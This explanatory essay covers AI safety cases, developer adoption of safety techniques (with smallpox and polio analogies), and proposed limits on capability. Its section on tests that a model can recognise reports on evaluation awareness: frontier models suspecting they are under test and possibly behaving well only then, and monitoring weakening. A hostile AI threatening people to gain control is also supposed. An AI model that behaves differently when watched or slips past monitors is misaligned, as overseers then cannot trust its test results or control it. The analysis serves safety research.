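Safety engineers call separate lines of evidence for one claim the *legs* of an argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* examines how much a second leg should increase confidence in the claim. People have long relied on different minds and methods to limit the effects of human error, and a safety argument can do the same.

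Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* compares an argument with two legs to a 1-of-2 system and analyses an idealised example with a Bayesian belief network, a model of how evidence about one thing changes the probability of others. The comparison also shows why a second leg may add less confidence than expected, since Knight and Leveson had already found that separately written programs can fail together.

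Suppose a claim rests on two legs, each with a 10% chance of being unsound, and loses its support only if both are unsound. If the legs are independent, the chance of that is 1%. If half of each leg's chance of being unsound comes from a shared assumption, it is 5.3%, and a third leg with the same assumption would lower it only to 5.0%. For example, one leg might be thousands of tests and the other a proof that the software meets its specification. If the specification leaves out an important danger, the tests probably won't cover it and the proof won't rule it out.

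Suppose that 1% of the bad techniques among the 1,000 candidates pass every test of a certain type because those tests share a weakness, while the remaining errors are still independent. Each test alone still passes 5% of bad candidates and 90% of good ones. After two tests, 59% of the candidates that pass both are good, compared with 87% when all errors were independent. That share is 60% after three tests and 57% after four. By then almost every bad candidate left is one that these tests can't catch, while each new test still rejects a tenth of the good ones, so passing another test is slight evidence *against* a candidate.

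So favourable evidence doesn't always increase confidence. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, also shows mathematically that more varied evidence can support a hypothesis less strongly than more uniform evidence. Still, a third test with a different weakness would be very valuable here. If it caught 95% of the bad candidates that had passed the first two tests, and passed 90% of the good ones, the share of passing candidates that are good would rise from 59% to 96%.

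### Tests that a model can recognise

The most worrying weakness that alignment tests could share is that a model might behave well only because it is being tested. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars. Test crashes show fairly well what will happen in real ones, and a manufacturer that misses a problem can usually recall the cars and fix it. The post, from Karnofsky's blog, gives four reasons why a good test result might mean less for an advanced AI:

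- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** Training may have made the AI honest, or only better at hiding its dishonesty. Armstrong, a champion cyclist, seemed unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated doping programme.
- **The King Lear problem.** An AI may behave well while people control it and differently once it has power over them, as Lear's daughters did.
- **The lab mice problem.** Researchers may be studying systems too limited to show the behaviour that matters.
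- **The first contact problem.** Nobody has any experience with systems far more capable than people.

The lab mice problem has eased as models have become more capable, but the same progress has made the Lance Armstrong problem worse. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results from December 2026.

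A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In its audits, Anthropic tried to measure something closer to whether the model acts on it. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine what was happening inside the model, and a judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 on this measure, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which might have become more careful, less careful, or different in some harmless way.

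Developers want *evaluation invariance*, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This becomes harder to establish as models suspect a test more often. Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 trials a model considers that it may be in a test, and that it misbehaves in none of the 1,000. If the suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour in such situations was below 0.3%. But if only the other 40 trials show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, the developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual, for example because they are shorter or simpler than the rest.

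Evaluation awareness could weaken several parts of a safety case at once. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Such an underestimate would directly affect the evidence from alignment tests, and could also affect the evidence from experience with earlier models if much of that experience came from tests. The evidence from the training process would probably suffer less, because it depends less on how the finished model behaves when someone is watching.

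Another option is to monitor models while they work, instead of relying on tests beforehand. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their monitors are often other AI models that review a model's actions, its written reasoning, or both. AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网科技, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

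### Who checks the safety case?

A safety case also needs reviewers who are willing to reject it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases a long-term aim, because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

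OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to make it difficult to approve a training run. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must write a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on that argument.

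If every reviewer has a veto, one objection blocks approval. This has the same trade-off as requiring a technique to pass every test. Suppose three reviewers each notice a serious flaw 60% of the time and wrongly block a sound case 10% of the time. If they judge independently, all three miss a serious flaw only 6% of the time, but at least one blocks a sound case 27% of the time. In practice they read the same document and work for the same company, so they will probably miss many of the same flaws. The written dissent may help, because its author's job is to look for what the others missed.

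Reviewers from outside the company should be more independent, but they need access to the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August argument. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot check whether the tests behind it were sound. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, after Anthropic announced new arrangements that give independent evaluators more access.

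## Does a safety technique have to be adopted by everyone?

A safety technique protects people only from the systems that developers build with it, so a discovery that works can still fail because some developers ignore it. How many of them have to use it depends on how much harm the remaining systems can do. There are three main possibilities:

- Every developer must adopt the technique, because a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe.
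- A sufficient share must adopt it, because safe systems can contain a few unsafe ones.
- The leaders are enough, because their systems can protect everyone from the weaker systems of other developers.

Suppose there are six developers and each decides independently. The table gives the chance that enough of them adopt.

| Who must adopt | Each adopts with chance 0.90 | Each adopts with chance 0.92 |
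|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| At least five | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| At least four | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The two leaders | 0.81 | 0.85 |

If all six developers must adopt the technique and each has a 0.90 chance of doing so, the chance of success is only slightly better than even. Small improvements help a lot because the six chances multiply. Raising each developer's chance from 0.90 to 0.92 is a relative increase of only 2%, but it makes adoption by all six 14% more likely.

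A high average chance of adoption can hide one reluctant developer. If five developers each have a 0.98 chance of adopting and the sixth has a 0.50 chance, the average is 0.90, but the chance that all six adopt is only 0.45. Making the five willing developers certain to adopt would raise that chance only to 0.50, while raising the reluctant developer's chance to 0.75 would raise it to 0.68. If five adopters were enough, the chance of success would be 0.95, and the reluctant developer would matter much less.

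### The argument for each structure

People who think everyone must adopt a safety technique usually believe that attack is easier than defence. Humans are fragile, and a hostile AI might gain control just by threatening a few important people. A safe system built a few months earlier may not be able to prevent that. If so, each extra developer adds to the danger, even one as careful as the rest.

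But each extra developer may also find the technique. Suppose each has a 20% chance of discovering it and, once somebody has found and shared it, a 95% chance of adopting it. If everyone must adopt it, the chance of success is 19% with one developer, 55% with eight and 35% with twenty. Adding developers helps at first because it makes discovery more likely, but eventually the falling chance of universal adoption outweighs that benefit.

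A safety technique may not need to be adopted by everyone, because the damage from unsafe systems may depend on how many there are and how much computing power they control. If safe systems do most of the world's work, they can watch for attacks, repair security flaws and deny unsafe systems resources. Adoption would then be measured by share of computing power, and a small careless developer would matter less than a large one. But nobody knows what share is enough, and widespread adoption would not protect against harm that one unsafe system could do alone.

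It may be enough for the leading developers to adopt a technique if only the most advanced systems are dangerous, or if those developers can use their lead to strengthen everyone's defences before others catch up. One careful developer could also influence the others by sharing a solution, producing clear evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, or showing that a safe system can still make money. But their lead will eventually run out. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, add to the problem because users can remove their safeguards. If such models were six months behind the leaders, the world would have six months to prepare for each new danger. Relying on the leaders also carries another risk, because a developer able to protect everyone might also be able to dominate them.

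These positions are less far apart than they seem. Suppose one leader must adopt in any case, and its systems can then protect the world from everyone else's with probability q. If they can't, the other five must adopt too. With a 0.9 chance of adoption for each developer, the chance of success is

0.9 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.9⁵].

This is 0.53 if the leader can't protect anyone (q = 0), 0.72 if it has an even chance of doing so, and 0.90 if it certainly can. The answer may change over time. A careful leader can probably do a lot of good while its rivals' systems are fairly weak, but q may be much lower once even the laggards' systems can design weapons that could kill most people.

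### The safety tax

A high safety tax makes developers less likely to adopt a technique, so a technically better discovery can be the worse one to have.

Imagine two techniques. The costly one has a 95% chance of working, but each developer has only a 70% chance of adopting it. The cheap one has a 70% chance of working, and each developer has a 97% chance of adopting it. With six developers, the chances of overall success are:

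| Who must adopt | Costly technique | Cheap technique |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| At least four | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Any one of them | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The technique with the lower safety tax is about five times as likely to succeed if everyone must adopt it, but the higher-tax technique is clearly better if a single adopter can protect the rest. Funders who disagree about whether everyone must adopt a technique will therefore disagree about which research is promising, even if they agree about how well each technique works. This matters for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, the two techniques to which Dung and Mai assigned the highest safety tax.

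Finding a safety technique that is hard to adopt can still be a good start, because later research may make it easier. If that work raised each developer's chance of adopting the technique from 70% to 90%, the chance of success in the top row would rise from 0.11 to 0.50. Such engineering has a predictable benefit but is easy to undervalue next to the original discovery.

A safety technique that slows development also affects who stays in the lead. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless rival, and the technique slows its progress by a fifth. The rival catches up after 30 months. If the technique halves the leader's progress, the rival catches up after a year. So the leader can stay ahead despite a large slowdown for a short time or a small one for much longer, and a plan that relies on the leaders has to work within that period.

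Careful developers who hold a large enough share of computing power today can lose it if careless developers grow faster. For example, if careful developers hold 90% of the computing power and double it every year, while careless ones hold 10% and quadruple theirs every year, the careless share reaches 47% after three years.

Some safety techniques improve a model's performance instead of reducing it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give training on human feedback as an example. Developers need no persuading to adopt such techniques, but the techniques also help them build more capable systems, which may create new dangers.

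### How smallpox vaccination reached every country

The smallpox vaccine is the best historical example of a discovery that had to reach everyone. The economist Scott Barrett has studied why the vaccination campaign succeeded, and his *Global Disease Eradication* explains how that success depended on adoption.

Let R₀ be the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each case infects (1 − p) × R₀ others on average. The disease dies out when this number is below 1, so the critical level of vaccination is

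p* = 1 − 1/R₀.

Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so a country has to vaccinate about 83% of its people, assuming that the vaccine always works and that people mix evenly. Eradication means eliminating the disease in every country. With N countries, the condition is

min(p₁, …, p_N) ≥ p*.

Only a sufficient share of people in each country need to be immune, because immune people protect their neighbours, but every country must reach that share.

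As other countries vaccinate more, fewer infections cross the border, so each country has less reason to vaccinate its own people. Barrett shows that in some cases a country still gains by eliminating the disease once every other country has, so countries only need to trust one another to do it. In other cases, elimination would cost the last country more than it gained, although the world as a whole would gain far more than the cost. Coordination isn't enough then, and others have to pay that country or compel it.

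A good smallpox vaccine existed long before there was a serious campaign to eradicate the disease. Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* tells the story from 1798, when Edward Jenner announced his vaccine and claimed that it could eradicate smallpox. Eradication became practical only in the early 1950s, when manufacturers could mass-produce a freeze-dried vaccine that didn't need refrigeration. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), rejected a campaign in 1953 and approved a Soviet proposal for one in 1959. Vaccinating everyone in the affected areas would have cost an estimated $98 million, but in the early 1960s the programme spent about $0.5 million a year.

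It also measured average coverage, which can be high even when some groups are poorly vaccinated. Some Indian districts reported 90% coverage and still had outbreaks, partly because vaccinators met their quotas by repeatedly vaccinating the same schoolchildren and missed children who weren't in school. Suppose R₀ is 5, so that 80% coverage should be enough. If four-fifths of a district has full coverage and an isolated fifth has 50%, the average is 90%, but each case in the isolated group still infects 2.5 others.

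A better-funded campaign against smallpox began in 1967, with two improvements that made the vaccine much easier to adopt. One was a forked needle that cost half a cent, made each vial go four times as far, and took a villager only 15 minutes to learn to use. The other was a new method in which teams searched villages, markets and houses for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone nearby. This worked even where general coverage was poor, so the campaign no longer depended on reaching nearly everybody in every district. The last endemic case was in Somalia in October 1977.

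According to Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, eradicating smallpox depended on others helping the countries that could not eliminate the disease on their own. Money for this was hard to raise, although theory suggests it should have been easy because the benefits were more than 400 times the cost (another of his papers gives a ratio of about 90). The initial vote for a budget of about $50,000 per country passed by only two votes, and cash donations in the first seven years came to less than $200,000 a year. Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, said it succeeded by the narrowest of margins.

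The final bill was small, with international donors paying $98 million and the affected countries $200 million. The Center for Global Development reports that every 26 days the United States, the largest donor, saves as much as it contributed in total, by no longer having to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it. Eradication hugely benefited everyone, but that did not guarantee that anyone would pay for the last few adopters.

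### Why polio is still here

Effective polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, but polio still isn't gone. In 1988, the world set a goal of eradicating it. *Challenges to global measles eradication* notes that the effort was meant to take 12 years, and that missed deadlines and rising costs have discouraged donors from backing a similar campaign against measles.

The polio eradication programme has been a great success by most standards. *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* credits it with cutting cases by at least 99%, from about 350,000 a year, but says eradication is by no means certain. Herriman (2026), in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, reports 52 confirmed cases of wild polio in 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan.

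Polio cases are now rising in Afghanistan and falling in Pakistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by late October 2026, and health officials there blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had only six cases, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026), after four national campaigns that reached more than 45 million children. Five of the six were in one province, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports 48 cases worldwide by 24 October, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

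Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017), in *Lessons From the Polio Endgame*, used a model of how the virus spreads to explain why the last cases are so hard to eliminate. Isolated groups get little protection from high immunity around them, and they can keep the virus circulating until their own vaccination coverage is high. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens see the failure to reach these groups as the root cause of the delays in eradicating polio.

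Polio's biology also makes it harder to eradicate than smallpox. A smallpox rash was easy to recognise, so teams could find nearly every outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. Many people with polio have no symptoms, which makes that method much less effective. Getting every developer to adopt an AI safety technique would be difficult for the same reason if nobody could see which developers were not using it.

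The comparison between eradicating a disease and getting every AI developer to adopt a safety technique has limits. Vaccination protects the person who accepts it, whereas a developer that adopts a costly safety technique may lose ground to its rivals. There are far fewer leading AI developers than countries, which makes agreement easier, but new developers can appear at any time. Eradication also ends the need for vaccination, while developers may have to keep using a safety technique for as long as they build advanced AI. If each of six developers independently has a 99% chance of using the technique throughout each year, the chance that none of them lapses in ten years is only about 55%.

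### What AI developers have agreed so far

Most agreements between AI developers commit them to a process rather than a particular technique. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a *safety framework*, a document explaining how a company will identify and manage severe risks. Bucknall and colleagues report that several leading developers had already published one, and that 13 more agreed to do so by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several leading Chinese developers signed a separate set of voluntary commitments.

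Not every developer joins voluntary agreements. When the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That is good progress if safety requires only a certain share of developers to take part, but not if it requires all of them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that competition can spread good practice, which he calls a race to the top. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and discusses passages in which he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did this, he says, those companies usually became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but thinks that the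 best current practice is still far from adequate, and that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence by competing in it. If safety requires practices to meet a minimum standard, getting every developer to a level below that standard achieves little.

Amodei also wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside each company, and that limit the pace of development. A law can help in a weakest-link structure because it acts on everyone at once. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of passing and would make each of six developers 99% likely to adopt a technique, and that without it each would be 76.5% likely. Each developer's overall chance is still 0.90, but the chance that all six adopt rises from 0.53 to 0.65. But a national law can't bind developers in other countries. Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that America has enough of a lead to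 take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that careful developers don't fall behind. It says that its pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models, put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

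The proposal relies on a measurement called *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word, take the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the model's *loss*, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

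Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure a few days earlier and published the company's figures. In remarks quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepts that publishing them shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks that a limit based on loss alone has serious drawbacks. Loss describes a model after *pretraining*, when it has learned to predict text, and doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o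 and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A limit on loss alone would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

A developer could also cheat the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly because it would never expect a word containing a Z, so it could stay within the limit while being more capable than its score suggested. They still think the proposal would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development, and harder to cheat than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

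A more basic problem is that, as Constantin notes, OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Barrett's work on disease suggests that a shared rule may be enough if each developer prefers to respect the limit as long as all the others do, but that the agreement needs enforcement if one of them would rather break it and take the lead.

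Enforcement may not have to be very strong. Suppose respecting the limit is worth 10 to a developer and breaking it is worth 12. If inspectors would catch a violation half the time and the penalty were 6, breaking the limit would be worth only 9 on average. Even a severe penalty would not deter violations without inspections to detect them.

Some of the necessary inspection is beginning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors. But commercial secrecy limits what those evaluators can tell everyone else. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment, it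 said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic therefore least wants to show the evidence to its rivals, who have to decide whether to trust its compliance.

### What rivals could work on together

If every developer must adopt a technique, the leaders have a selfish reason to give it to their rivals. This has a precedent in the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides clearly benefited from avoiding an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing much about the weapons.

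They look for AI safety work with similar advantages, and consider four ways that cooperation could go wrong. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival the chance to do deliberate harm, such as hiding a flaw in a shared tool. They then compare four areas of work:

- *Verification mechanisms* check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. This work usually doesn't make AI more capable. However, inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a rival could hide a weakness in a checking tool so that it could pretend to comply later. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would make that harder.
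- *Protocols* are written standards, for instance for reporting accidents. They mostly record what all sides already know, so they reveal little, though countries may try to shape them to their own advantage.
- *Infrastructure* includes software and computing power for safety research. Rivals could use much of it for other purposes.
- *Evaluations* test what a model can do. Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons, for example, can involve secret information.

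Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the first two areas are easier for rivals to share than the other two. They analysed the risks but didn't measure how past projects had turned out, and they don't advise against cooperation on the harder areas. They also don't compare the benefits, which could be largest where cooperation is riskiest.

This conclusion fits quite well with a weakest-link structure, where safety depends on every developer. Limits on AI development would require rivals to check each other's claims, and verification mechanisms could let them do so. Sharing an alignment technique may be harder, because a method that makes a model reliably do what its developer wants is also commercially valuable. A low safety tax therefore makes a technique more attractive to adopt, but may make developers less willing to share it.

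### The danger of one technique for all

If every developer adopts the same technique, a hidden flaw in it affects all of them. Suppose each technique has a 10% chance of such a flaw, independent of the others. The table compares six developers who all use the same technique with six who each use a different one.

| Developers that must be safe | Same technique | Six different techniques |
|---|---|---|
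| All six | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| At least five | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| At least four | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Any one | 0.90 | 0.999999 |

As with research projects that share a premise, using the same methods helps when everyone must succeed but hurts when only a few need to. People who expect the leaders to protect everyone else should therefore worry a lot about those leaders using the same methods.

Another advantage of uniformity is that many researchers can test the same technique, and anyone who finds a flaw can warn every user. If this testing cut the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to 4%, the shared technique would have a 96% chance of protecting everyone. Variety would still be slightly safer if four safe developers are enough. Recovery is also hard when every system fails at once, whereas if only one developer's system fails, the others could learn from it in time.

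The oral polio vaccine prevented a vast amount of disease, but using it almost everywhere gave many places the same weakness. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread and slowly regain its strength where too few people are immune. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens list outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio in Nigeria and Pakistan among the emergencies facing the polio campaign.

Developers could get most of both benefits by sharing one technique and adding different protections of their own. Suppose the shared technique has a 10% chance of a flaw, and each of six developers adds a separate layer that would keep its systems safe 70% of the time if the shared technique failed. The extra layers raise the chance that all six are safe from 0.90 to 0.91, the chance that at least four are safe from 0.90 to 0.97, and the chance that at least one is safe from 0.90 to 0.9999. This works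 only if the extra layers don't interfere with the shared technique or have the same flaw.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries may find it easier to agree on protocols that specify outcomes instead of actions. For instance, a rule could require developers to show that their models don't deceive users, but let them choose how to meet it. A rule that required a particular training method would be easier to check, but every developer's models would share that method's weaknesses.
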